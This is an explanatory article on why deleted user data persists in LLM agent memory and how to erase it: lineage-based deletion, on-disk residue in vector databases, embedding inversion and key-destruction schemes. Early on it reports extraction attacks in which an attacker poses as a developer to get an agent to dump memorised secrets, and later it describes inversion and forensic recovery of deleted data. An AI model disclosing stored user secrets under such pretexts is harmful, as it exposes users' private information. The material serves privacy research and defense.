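- **Personalization recall** is the share of questions about the user that the agent answers correctly. An answer counts as correct if its embedding is close enough to that of the expected answer, or if it contains all the important words.
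- **Adversarial extraction rate** is the share of canaries that an attacker can get the agent to repeat exactly. The attacker asks for the secret, asks what the agent remembers about the user, or poses as a developer who needs a memory dump.

These are the averages when the agent retrieved one, three or six items per question:

| What the memory stores | Recall, Gemma 3 12B | Extraction, Gemma 3 12B | Recall, GPT-4o-mini | Extraction, GPT-4o-mini |
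|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts cut extraction by about 60% on both models and cost about five percentage points of recall. (The abstract that Chen and colleagues published for the ICML conference gives older figures of 76% for Gemma and 64% for GPT-4o-mini.)

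When memory held the original messages, retrieving more items helped both the user and the attacker. When Gemma retrieved six items instead of one, recall rose from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to about 90%. When memory held key facts instead, extraction stayed flat because most canaries were no longer in memory. In LoCoMo's longer histories, however, extraction from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as the agent retrieved more.

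The researchers compared the three ways of storing histories by averaging the best recall available at each tolerated extraction rate from 0 to 1. On this measure, Gemma scored 0.27 with original messages and 0.39 with key facts.

When the researchers checked individual facts, they found that summarising made those that depended on exact strings harder to recall, while facts that a model could paraphrase survived almost unchanged. A summary is therefore more likely to lose the digits of Alice's door code than the news that Ben is having chemotherapy.

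### Five ways to delete a canary

Chen and colleagues then had the software delete the canaries and repeated the attacks. They tested the original messages and the summaries separately and reported whichever leaked more, which they call the forgetting residue score. These are the results for Gemma with key facts:

| Deletion mode | What the software does | Canaries still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
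| None | Leaves everything in place, as a control | 21% |
| Original text only | Removes the canary from the messages but leaves the old embeddings and the summaries | 21% |
| Original text, then new summaries | Also recomputes the embeddings and summarises the affected sessions again | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the canary from messages and summaries, recomputes embeddings and drops empty items | 0% |
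| Redaction marker | Replaces the canary with a marker in messages and summaries, and recomputes embeddings | 0% |

Summarising had already removed about four fifths of the canaries, and deleting the original text had no measurable effect on the rest, leaving 21% recoverable. The result with GPT-4o-mini was nearly the same, at 22%. The deletion test used only 50 histories, so the 21% figure has a confidence interval of 15% to 26%.

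All three successful modes changed the summaries as well as the messages. Two of them found the canary by searching for its exact text, which wouldn't work for a paraphrased diagnosis. To find a summary that describes Ben's illness in other words, the software needs a record of which messages were in the model's input when it wrote the summary.

### The dependence set of a message

Ohrimenko defines the items to delete by what was in the prompt. Let context(m′) be the set of messages in the prompt when the model wrote m′. The dependence set of a message m is then

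Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ such that m ∈ context(m′)

Dep(m) contains the message m, every reply the model wrote with m in the prompt, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in the prompt, and so on. A deletion is complete when it removes all of Dep(m) from the history and nothing else.

In the paper's example, the user says "I live in Paris" in message 1 and then asks three questions. The odd-numbered messages come from the user and the even-numbered ones from the model. The software gives the model only the earlier messages that seem relevant to each question:

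| Reply | Messages in its prompt | Delete with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

The dependence set of message 1 is therefore {1, 2, 4, 8}. A search for messages that mention living in Paris would find only 1 and 2, but replies 4 and 8 also reveal the location. In the Gemini test described earlier, replies about the Seine and the Louvre revealed the city. When the user then asked for help with a job application that required a preferred city, Gemini wrote that it was Paris.

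Reply 6 can be kept only because message 1 wasn't in its prompt. If every prompt had included the whole conversation, all four replies would have to be deleted. How an agent builds its prompts therefore determines how much else must be deleted along with a message.

### How DeLLM deletes a message

Ohrimenko built this idea into a system called DeLLM, which sits between the user and the model. The system stores every message in a database and records the lineage as a graph, with an arrow from each message to every reply generated with that message in the prompt.

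When the user asks something, DeLLM searches the database for up to five similar messages and sends them to the model with the question. Each request starts a new session, so the model can't use anything else from the conversation. DeLLM then saves the question and the reply and adds the new arrows to the graph.

When the user asks DeLLM to forget something, it finds the messages that match the request, follows the dependency links to everything derived from them, and deletes them all. It doesn't save the request itself, because saving "forget that I live in Paris" would put the fact back into the history.

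Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people and on TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models correctly answered questions about facts the user had asked to delete:

| Test and model | DeLLM before | DeLLM after | Ordinary memory after | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, gpt-4.1-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 96% | 1% |
| People, gpt-5-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 98.5% | 1.7% |
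| Authors, gpt-4.1-nano | 95% | 27.5% | 70% | 32.5% |
| Authors, gpt-5-nano | 92.5% | 37.5% | 95% | 35% |

On questions about the deleted facts, DeLLM did roughly as well as a model with no memory, which sometimes guessed correctly. Its answers about the other facts didn't get worse, and on the authors test they improved from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano.

The ordinary memory is a weak baseline because it kept the whole conversation in the prompt and relied on the model to follow a request to forget. A stronger baseline, tested on 20 of the invented people, deleted messages by similarity search. With a threshold that left 9% of the deleted facts answerable, the search also removed enough unrelated messages to cut correct answers about the other facts from 100% to 86%. When it deleted enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate, only 25.8% of those answers were correct.

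DeLLM gives the model five messages instead of the full history, which can lower accuracy. On questions about long conversations between two people, gpt-4.1-nano scored 79% with DeLLM and 84% with the full history. But on the DeLLM paper's own test, it scored 89% with DeLLM and 68% with the full history, probably because the long prompt made the relevant fact harder to find.

In these tests, each request quoted the exact statement to delete. Real requests are vaguer, and lineage doesn't link one user message to another. If the user also wrote "I usually run next to the Seine", that message doesn't depend on "I live in Paris", so the system won't find it by following the graph. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system is about to delete and asking them to confirm.

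### Two rules for recording parents

DeLLM treats every message in the prompt as a parent of the reply, even if the model did not use it. Ameur and colleagues call this the sound rule and compared it with a more selective one, the attributed rule. Under the attributed rule, a memory's only parents are the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to its own.

They planted secrets in the LoCoMo conversations and applied both rules to the same memories, so that only the recorded lineage differed. An attacker then searched for the forgotten secrets with access to all the files and current encryption keys. (The system erased items by destroying keys that follow the lineage.) In the table, a secret counts as recovered if the attacker learned at least its topic:

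| What the system erased | Recovered, 1.5-billion-parameter writer | Items erased in that run | Recovered, 7-billion-parameter writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message only | 22 of 35 | 35 | 67 of 71 |
| The message and its descendants, attributed rule | 3 of 35 | 56 | 13 of 71 |
| The message and its descendants, sound rule | 0 of 35 | 526 | 0 of 71 |

The larger model was more likely to copy details. It copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into derived memories, so better models don't necessarily solve this problem.

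The attributed rule fails when a detail is a small part of a memory about something else. If Alice's daily summary is mostly about her trip to Lisbon, its embedding will be closest to messages about flights, even if one clause mentions a new door code. The rule would then leave her door-code message out of the summary's parents.

Applying the sound rule doesn't require guessing what influenced the model. If a message was in neither the prompt nor the ancestry of anything in the prompt, the model can't have copied the code from it. The model could still have learned the code from its training data or from another message in which Alice repeated it. Within those limits, the sound rule, unlike the attributed rule, supports a claim that the system has erased everything derived from a message. But in the first run, the sound rule erased more than nine times as many items as the attributed rule.

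### How many memories a deletion removes

A short calculation explains the size of this loss. Suppose a memory has f source turns, counting the messages the model read directly and those behind any earlier memories it read. Users then ask the agent to forget a share p of all turns, chosen at random. Each source turn has a probability of 1 − p of not being among them. Under the sound rule, the memory survives only if this is true of all f turns, so

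probability of survival = (1 − p)^f

Suppose users delete 1% of turns, independently of one another, and a memory is removed if any turn it was written from is deleted. A memory written from 4 turns then survives with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, and one written from 100 turns survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%.

In Ameur and colleagues' tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, forgetting 1% of turns erased 3.8% of memories when the model wrote facts from windows of four turns, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. Each fact had 3.8 source turns on average, and each summary had 181.5. The summaries had so many because the model also read earlier memories before writing each one, and those came from still earlier ones.

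The formula predicts that 77.2% of session summaries would not survive, based on calculating each summary's survival probability and then averaging. Using the mean of 181.5 source turns instead would give 83.9%. The two differ because survival falls steeply at first and then levels off as the number of source turns grows. For example, if half the memories have 4 source turns and half have 196, the mean is 100. The first half survive 96.1% of the time and the second half 13.9%, for an average of 55.0%, but the formula gives only 36.6% for a memory with 100 source turns.

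The prediction is still about four points above the measured loss. The gap may be due to chance, since many summaries share the same sources and the researchers averaged only three random draws.

### Smaller windows and rewriting

Losing 73% of an agent's memories to erase 1% of its messages is hard to justify to a user who wanted to remove one door code. Most of the erased memories probably contain no trace of the code. The loss can be greater in existing software. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so every memory written soon after a forgotten message counts as a descendant of that message. When Ameur and colleagues applied the sound rule to Mem0 in a test with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories survived.

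They tried two remedies. The first was to write memories from short windows and keep earlier memories out of the prompt, which makes f small. The second was to rewrite the erased memories from the remaining messages. The table shows the quality of the agent's answers, scored from 0 to 100 by how many words they share with the correct answer. It covers only questions whose evidence the user had not asked to forget.

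| How the model writes memories | Nothing forgotten | 1% forgotten | 1% forgotten, then rewritten | 10% forgotten | 10% forgotten, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| From four-turn windows | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Rewriting restored quality in every case. After 1% of turns were deleted, the session writer had to redo 169 of its 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The window writer had to redo only 57 short windows.

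On this evidence, the objection is a good argument against writing memories from long prompts, but not against the sound rule. Short windows gave better answers even before any deletion. That advantage may shrink with stronger models, since small models lose many details when they summarise a long session. Short windows are also less suited to conclusions that draw on several conversations, such as that Alice's parcels go missing whenever she travels.

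Short windows are riskier for an operator that doesn't track which summaries and facts came from which messages, because a model copies more of the text exactly when it reads less at a time. In one test with two-turn windows, erasing only the message left all 11 secrets recoverable, compared with 7 when the model summarised whole sessions.

Rewriting also requires the other source messages to still exist. An operator that deletes its session logs after 30 days, as storage limitation may require, can't rewrite a three-month-old summary when Alice asks it to remove one detail. It would have to delete the whole summary or edit it directly, which could miss a paraphrase of the detail. Deleting the whole summary loses less information when each summary covers a short window of only a few messages.

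The case for the sound rule is weaker when a user corrects a fact instead of deleting it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested a graph that records only the sources that materially support each memory. The graph skipped 44% to 45% of the descendants that full lineage includes, but still repaired 97% to 100% of the outdated information. If the landlord changes Alice's lock, the agent doesn't need to update a summary that never used the old code. But if she wants the code erased, a method that misses up to 3% of outdated information could leave it in her profile.

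### Withdrawing everything before repairing it

Rewriting a summary takes time, and the agent may use the old one in the meantime. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withdrawing everything derived from a deleted message from use before repairing any of it. The system also handles corrections and changes to tools.

After a deletion, it follows the lineage to every affected item and blocks the agent from using it. For each descendant, it then decides whether it can recalculate the item, have a model write it again, or only remove it. Some repairs depend on others, since a profile built from a daily summary needs the new summary first. Repairs also cost computation, so the system chooses the set that maximises

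Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

where wᵢ is the value of repairing item i, cᵢ is the cost, and λ sets how much the cost matters. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the system repairs the item and 0 if it doesn't, and it can choose an item only if it also chooses everything that item needs. A standard graph algorithm finds the exact solution. The system then carries out the repairs in order, tests each result, and puts back the ones that pass.

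Six existing memory systems, including mem0, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after such an event. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the lineage is complete. It restored far less than the rewriting by Ameur and colleagues. After deletions, it restored 22.4% of the items it considered for repair on a test of tool use, and 5.1% on a test of long tasks. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only 24.6% and 5.5%. Many items on the second test were records and final answers that couldn't be reproduced without the deleted input, whereas a session summary can usually draw on many other messages.

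MemoRepair is very sensitive to gaps in the lineage. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a whole branch of descendants. An agent could easily create such a gap by reading a notes file through a tool that doesn't report to the memory system. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls how reliably memory systems can carry a deletion through to derived items an open question.

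Withdrawal is only logical deletion, so the operator still has to remove the withdrawn items from storage.

### Replaying a session without the item

Deleting a stored memory doesn't undo its effects if the agent has already used it in its plans during the current session. The software that runs the model also caches intermediate calculations for text the model has read, to avoid processing it again. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose returning the session to the point before the item arrived and replaying the rest without it. They call this execution-state unlearning, although it doesn't change the model's weights.

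Suppose a session has T steps and the item first appears at step τ. Everything up to step τ − 1 is the same as if the agent had never seen the item, so the software can keep it. Every later state may contain traces of the item, and each has to be calculated from the one before. Replaying therefore takes

T − τ + 1 steps

and the researchers prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer. If Alice mentions her code at step 90 of a 100-step session, the software replays 11 steps. If she mentions it at step 1, it has to replay all 100.

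The researchers tested the method on three sets of agent tasks, mainly with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the stored memory while the session continued made no difference, and the agent still leaked the item in 86% to 100% of cases. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work better when they tried a single task. But when they asked it six different questions, including one about what it had been told to forget, it revealed the item in answer to at least one of them every time.

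Another test measured whether a deleted preference still influenced the agent's choices. The user stated a preference against one of two similar providers, then withdrew it. An agent that had never been given the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the researchers removed the original statement but kept the notes derived from it, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time without mentioning the preference. A search for the deleted text would have missed this influence. After a replay, the rate returned to 32%.

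Replaying required the model to process 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for restarting the session. Most of this saving came from reusing the cache for the steps before the item, which alone would have reduced the restart to 202 tokens. The rest depends on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the item, and the researchers had set up the sessions so that half of the later steps were unrelated.

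The method needs a full record of what the user and the tools sent to the agent, and the operator has to remove the item from that record too. It also assumes that the user would have typed the same things afterwards without the deleted item. If Alice later wrote "use the code I gave you", that message would stay in the replayed session and make little sense. During a replay, the software simulates actions such as sending an email so that they don't happen twice, but it can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

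## What remains on disk after deletion

After the software has found every item that contains Alice's door code, it still has to remove those items from storage, and a delete command can succeed while leaving the bytes in place. When SQLite, the small database that mem0 uses, deletes a row, it normally just marks the space as free, and the old text stays there until new data overwrites it. Until then, anyone who reads the raw file can find the door code, even though the software can no longer retrieve it.

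Ameur and colleagues measured residue, meaning what someone can still recover about an item after its deletion. They planted 35 secrets in messages, deleted the messages in the ordinary way, and then searched the files byte by byte. They found all 35 secrets still in free pages.

Replicas, which are live copies of a database on other machines, run the same delete command and leave the deleted data in their own free pages. Change histories, backups and caches also keep copies.

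### Three secrets in mem0's files

Ameur and colleagues also tested mem0 2.2.1 through its normal interface. They gave it six messages, two of which contained secrets: a door code with the building manager's name, and a confirmation number from a vet. Mem0 wrote 11 memories from these messages. The researchers then searched for memories about each topic and called the delete function on every match, which removed three memories.

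All three secrets were still on disk after the deletion, although no remaining memory mentioned them. A user who checked the memories would have concluded that the deletion had worked. Some of the text was in mem0's history database, which stores the text of deleted memories by design. The rest was in a SQLite file belonging to Qdrant, mem0's default vector database.

Clearing free pages would not remove the history entries, because they are live data. The operator would have to delete the entries first and then clear the space they occupied. In a longer run with 60 messages, mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, and six secrets remained in the history database. Both runs were small, but the cause is in mem0's code, so the same thing should happen in any installation that keeps the default history.

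### Why a search index keeps deleted vectors

Many vector databases search embeddings with an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a layered graph that links each item's embedding, or vector, to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one point in the top layer, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer, then continues in the layer below. Upper layers have fewer points and longer links, so the search covers most of the distance in a few steps. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so searching a million items takes only about twice as many steps as searching a thousand.

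Each vector is part of the search route to other vectors. *SHINE* (2025), a design for large HNSW indexes, points out that removing one can make others unreachable. Most systems avoid this by marking the vector as deleted, so that searches still pass through it but leave it out of the results. According to *MERIT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to remove vectors, marking is almost instantaneous but leaves the graph out of date. Operators commonly rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions.

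Operators may have little reason to remove vectors promptly once they are marked as deleted. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) compared several methods while deleting 80% of an index in small batches. Searches found the correct neighbours more often with marking than with any other method, including periodic rebuilding. However, the index never shrank, and searches eventually needed about three times as many comparisons as with the paper's own repair method. An operator whose users seldom delete anything would hardly notice either problem, so the marked vectors could stay on disk for years.

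### Vectors recovered from three systems

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested whether someone could read vectors left on disk after deletion (*Ghost Vectors*, June 2026). They stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in each of three systems and deleted 500.

- **ChromaDB** returned nothing for the deleted items, but its files stayed the same size. A lower-level function retrieved all 500 vectors intact from the index file.
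- **FAISS**, a search library, has no delete function for the type of index they tested. An application can only stop showing the item.
- **Weaviate**'s files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion. The researchers couldn't read its file format, so they inferred from the growth that the vectors were still there.

The paper presents this as confirmation on three systems, but only the ChromaDB test directly shows vectors surviving a delete command. Some databases run a background cleanup that later removes vectors marked as deleted, which would limit how long they remain on disk.

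The attacker in this study can read the raw files, for example as an employee, through a badly configured cloud folder, or from a stolen backup. Someone who can only send searches can't retrieve the vectors. The researchers suggest that search times could reveal whether a database had removed a vector or only marked it as deleted, but the difference was 1.5 millionths of a second, which ordinary network delays would probably hide.

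### Turning a vector back into text

An attacker who has a vector still needs to work out what text it represents, which is known as embedding inversion. A common approach is to guess a sentence, compute its embedding and compare it with the stolen one. A model trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings then revises the guess to bring the two closer, and the process repeats. Vec2Text, a method from 2023, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

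Chakraborttii and colleagues ran a ready-made version of Vec2Text on deleted vectors. The overlap score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the original and the reconstruction.

| Deleted data | Records | Details recovered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | Not counted separately | 0.207 |
| Biographies of living people | 98 | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names, 6.2% of organisations | 0.185 |
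| Invented patient records | 1,000 | 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses; no dates of birth or record numbers | 0.085 |
| Simulated patient histories (Synthea) | 1,000 | All age and gender markers | 0.290 |
| Real intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) | 100 | Almost nothing | Below 0.01 |
| Texts embedded with an OpenAI model | Not stated | Almost nothing | 0.020 |

The score of 0.085 for the invented patients is weak evidence that the attack reconstructed their records as a whole, because Vec2Text produces fluent text even when a vector contains no useful information. When the researchers added enough noise to destroy the Wikipedia vectors, the overlap was still about 0.073. The paper's comparison group, encrypted vectors, scored 0, which makes the attack's scores look more impressive.

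The names are better evidence because the attack produced no patient's surname when run on 200 random vectors, although 42% of the outputs contained a person's name. The researchers also picked 50 deleted Wikipedia biographies with names and places that appeared nowhere in the remaining data. The attack recovered some of these details from nine of the biographies, and these details could only have come from the deleted vectors.

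The attack model did poorly on the intensive-care notes because it had not learned clinical language. After further training on medical text and a more thorough search for wording, the overlap rose to 0.232. An attacker who copies a vector today could therefore recover more of its text later with a better tool.

Deleted photographs were easier to identify. In a set of 158 people, the researchers matched vectors of deleted face images to the right person 99% of the time. This required the database to still hold labelled images of the same people.

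### Newer attacks and short texts

OpenAI's embeddings resisted the ready-made tool because its makers had built it for a different embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes trained new versions of Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with one for GTR-base, an older open model. They tested 800 texts of each type, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

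| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same general requests, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and many requests of this kind begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of". The attack model may have predicted some of this wording without using the embedding. Still, the facts an agent extracts are often about as short as these requests, which makes them better targets for the attack than a long article.

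Other recent attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovered the main meaning of texts without training a separate attack for each embedding model. In *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attack software learns during the attack how the target's embeddings relate to its own. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs the text from the vector alone, without repeated comparisons. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compared published attacks and found that all required either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access is easy to get when the model is a public service.

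Exact digits are harder to recover than general meaning, which gives Alice's door code some protection. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, ran Vec2Text on leaked passwords such as "lamborghin1" and recovered only a fraction of them. But an attacker who knows roughly how the agent words its facts can test candidates instead of reconstructing the sentence. Ameur and colleagues gave their attacker the correct sentence mixed with 99 others that had different numbers and names. After logical deletion, the attacker used the vectors to pick the right one for 26 of 35 secrets. A five-digit code has 100,000 possible values, so a real search would be harder, but a computer can embed that many short sentences quickly.

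Storing each number in an embedding less precisely saves space and may also make it harder to reconstruct the original text. Seputis and colleagues found that 8-bit storage was effective at reducing reconstruction while keeping search useful. Chakraborttii and colleagues found much less protection, with 8-bit vectors keeping 93% of the original overlap score. This compression is therefore not a reliable form of deletion.

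### Deleted chats in a phone's memory

Data from a deleted chat can remain in a device's working memory even if the chat was never saved to disk. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik et al.) describes ORISA, a Georgia Tech tool for investigating Android apps that run a language model on the phone. One such app, Iris, saved no chats to storage, but its working memory held the conversation's tokens and the model's intermediate calculations. When the user deleted a chat, Iris discarded its reference to this data without erasing the data.

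The researchers tested ten apps with three small models on a Pixel 6. They used context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 256 and 512 tokens. After deleting each chat, they recovered every token in the window and, on average, 38% of the older tokens no longer in it.

ORISA can also load the recovered data into a new session with a larger context window, so an investigator can question the model. In one test, the researchers had told the model 100 invented facts, of which 14 were still in its context window. In the reconstructed session, the model listed 26.

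Xu and colleagues argue that investigators can treat answers from a reconstructed session as credible evidence, because the original and reconstructed sessions performed identically on 450 test questions. But both sessions made the same mistakes, inventing answers to 26 of the 150 questions about information nobody had given the model. The recovered text is safer evidence of what a suspect typed than those answers are.

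The tool needs a copy of the app's working memory, taken while the app is still running and before a new chat overwrites the old data. Closing the app completely or restarting the phone after deleting a chat should therefore prevent this kind of recovery. The researchers had administrator access to their phone, while police might use commercial tools or undisclosed security flaws. Keverenge (2026), in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*, notes that the research doesn't establish whether anyone can similarly recover chats from cloud-based chatbots.

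### Rebuilding, overwriting and expiring backups

An operator can remove deleted vectors by building a new index from the live ones. This took 2.25 seconds in a test by Chakraborttii and colleagues with 500 deleted vectors, but production databases can hold tens of millions of vectors or more. Repairing the existing index's graph is faster. In *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Hua et al. (2025) reconnected the neighbours of deleted points in 6.8% of the time a full rebuild took, with nearly the same search quality. This repair doesn't erase the deleted vectors, so the operator also has to overwrite them.

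Rebuilding the index keeps deleted vectors out of the new index file, where a later intruder would otherwise find them. But an attacker who copied the index beforehand can still invert every vector, so Chakraborttii and colleagues rate a rebuild as no better than marking vectors as deleted. A rebuild also doesn't affect the text in databases and histories, and the old index file may remain in free disk space.

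Overwriting deleted content adds little overhead for a small database. SQLite has a setting that replaces deleted content with zeros, which requires extra writes. The operator has to apply it to every replica, and it doesn't erase text that a history table still holds as live data. Solid-state drives usually write new data to a different physical location and leave the old bytes in place until the drive reclaims the space. The operator generally can't control this on rented cloud storage.

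An operator that keeps backups only briefly doesn't have to search or rewrite them to remove deleted data, because old copies expire on schedule. But an operator that keeps backups for a week can't use them to undo damage that it discovers after a month. The schedule also doesn't remove copies made separately, such as a snapshot that a developer took for testing.

The delays add up. If the operator rebuilds the index every R days and keeps each backup for B days, the last backup containing a deleted vector can survive for up to

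R + B days

after the deletion. With weekly rebuilds and 30-day backups, Alice's door code could remain in a backup for 37 days. Nightly rebuilds would reduce this to 31. An operator that rebuilds only after a certain number of deletions can't give Alice any such limit, because a store with few deletions might take years to reach that number.

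## Erasure by destroying encryption keys

Overwriting works only on copies the operator can find, and waiting for backups to expire can take weeks. Cryptographic erasure avoids both problems if the system encrypted the data before storing it.

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn text into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes. Anyone with the key can turn it back. Without it, an attacker has to guess among about 10⁷⁷ possible values for a 256-bit key. Suppose the system encrypts Alice's message "My new door code is 74200" before writing it to disk, and keeps the key on a separate machine. The database, its replicas and last night's backup then contain the message only as ciphertext. When Alice asks the agent to forget the message, the operator destroys the key, and nobody can read any of the copies, including those the operator didn't know about.

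Destroying the key leaves the ciphertext in place, so the erasure lasts only as long as the encryption remains unbroken. If someone finds a way to break the cipher in twenty years, an old backup could become readable again.

### The conditions in NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts this method under certain conditions. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set them out in a public draft of NIST's guidance that July. The main ones are:

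- The system must encrypt all the data before storing it. If Alice's message was on the disk in plain text for a week before the operator turned on encryption, destroying the key does nothing to that earlier copy.
- The operator must know where the keys are and destroy every copy, including any in a backup or with an outside company. If the system encrypted the key under a second key, the operator can destroy the second one instead.

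The draft notes that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable option for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical drives. It also warns that encryption software often keeps its keys in ordinary files. Chakraborttii and colleagues give the example of keys stored in a SQLite database, where an ordinary delete command leaves them in free pages, just as it does with deleted messages.

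NIST published the final edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025, replacing one from 2014. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition covers more types of key and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the final text calls for at least 128-bit security and favours erasing whole devices, since selective erasure is harder to verify. NIST wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that dispose of or reuse storage equipment. A request for an agent to forget one door code always requires selective erasure, so the operator has to decide how much data each key should cover.

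### One key per user, period or item

With one key per user, the operator can erase everything about Alice by destroying her key when she closes her account. With one key per month, it can destroy October's key at the end of November and erase all of October's working data without searching for it. With one key per item, it can erase a single message.

An operator can also erase a small part of the data encrypted under a single key. It re-encrypts everything it wants to keep under a new key and then destroys the old one. This also makes older backups of the kept data unreadable, so the operator needs to make a new backup before destroying the old key.

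| Each key covers | Destroying it erases | To forget only Alice's message | The daily summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | Everything about Alice | Encrypt the rest of her data under a new key, then destroy the old one | Readable with the new key |
| One period | Everything from that period | Encrypt the rest of the period under a new key, then destroy the old one | Readable with the new key |
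| One item | That item | Destroy the message's key | Readable with its own key |

In all three cases the summary still contains 74200 and can still be decrypted. Destroying Alice's only key would remove the summary, along with the record of her peanut allergy and everything else the agent has stored about her. Destroying the key for the whole period would remove the summary written that evening, but not the profile entry that the agent wrote from it a week later.

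Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version of period keys in which each user has a separate series of periods, and a deletion request ends that user's current period. Encrypting 500 deleted vectors and discarding the key took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds when each vector had its own key. Their attack recovered no personal details after the key was discarded. But the unreadable vectors stayed in the search index as noise, and searches found 90.4% of the correct top ten results instead of all of them.

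This procedure encrypts the vectors only when it handles the deletion request, so a backup from the previous day could still contain them unencrypted. NIST's first condition is meant to prevent this.

### A secret that can lose one key

Giving each item its own key allows the most precise erasure, but an agent with a million memories would need a million keys, and the operator would have to protect each one and be able to destroy it. With a pseudorandom function, the system doesn't have to store them all. The function computes a random-looking key from one secret and the item's tag, a random number that identifies the item. The same secret and tag always give the same key, so the system can store the secret instead of the keys and compute each key when needed.

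However, if the system can compute every key from the secret, it can recompute any key it destroys. A puncturable function prevents this. Puncturing it at one tag replaces the secret with a new one that can compute every key except the one for that tag.

Suppose, for example, that tags have three bits, which allows eight items, from 000 to 111. The system starts with a random number called the root. A hash function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, turns the root into two numbers labelled 0 and 1. It then turns each of these into two more, and the eight numbers on the third level are the keys. To find the key for item 010, the system starts at the root and calculates 0, then 01, then 010.

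To forget item 010, the system destroys the root and keeps only the numbers labelled 1, 00 and 011. It can still compute the other seven keys, because 1 produces the four keys from 100 to 111, 00 produces 000 and 001, and 011 is already a key. Computing key 010 would require the root, 0 or 01, and nobody can work back to those from the three remaining numbers.

*HOLEPUNCH*, by Ratliff, Goh and colleagues, applies this kind of function to files, because the controllers in modern drives silently duplicate data and make overwriting unreliable. Holepunch treats each file as independent, so it would erase Alice's message but leave the summary readable.

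### Keys computed from parents' keys

Ameur and colleagues built their system, Linera, to erase the summary as well. It makes the key of each derived item depend on the keys of its parents, the items from which the agent wrote it. A source item x has the key

k(x) = F(S, x)

where F is the puncturable function, S is the current secret and x stands for the item's tag. A derived item x with parents p₁ to pₘ has the key

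k(x) = HKDF(k(p₁) ‖ … ‖ k(pₘ) ‖ F(S, x); I(x))

HKDF is a standard one-way function for making keys, ‖ joins numbers end to end, and I(x) is a label containing the item's tag.

Suppose the agent writes summary R from Alice's message M, and profile entry P from R. (A real summary would have more parents, since Linera counts everything in the prompt.) The three keys are

k(M) = F(S, M)

k(R) = HKDF(k(M) ‖ F(S, R); I(R))

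k(P) = HKDF(k(R) ‖ F(S, P); I(P))

When Alice asks the agent to forget M, Linera punctures S at M's tag, so the system can no longer compute k(M). It can still compute F(S, R), but k(R) also requires k(M), so it can't compute k(R). Without k(R), it can't compute k(P) either. This single puncture makes the message, the summary and the profile entry unreadable in every database and backup, without the system having to find them.

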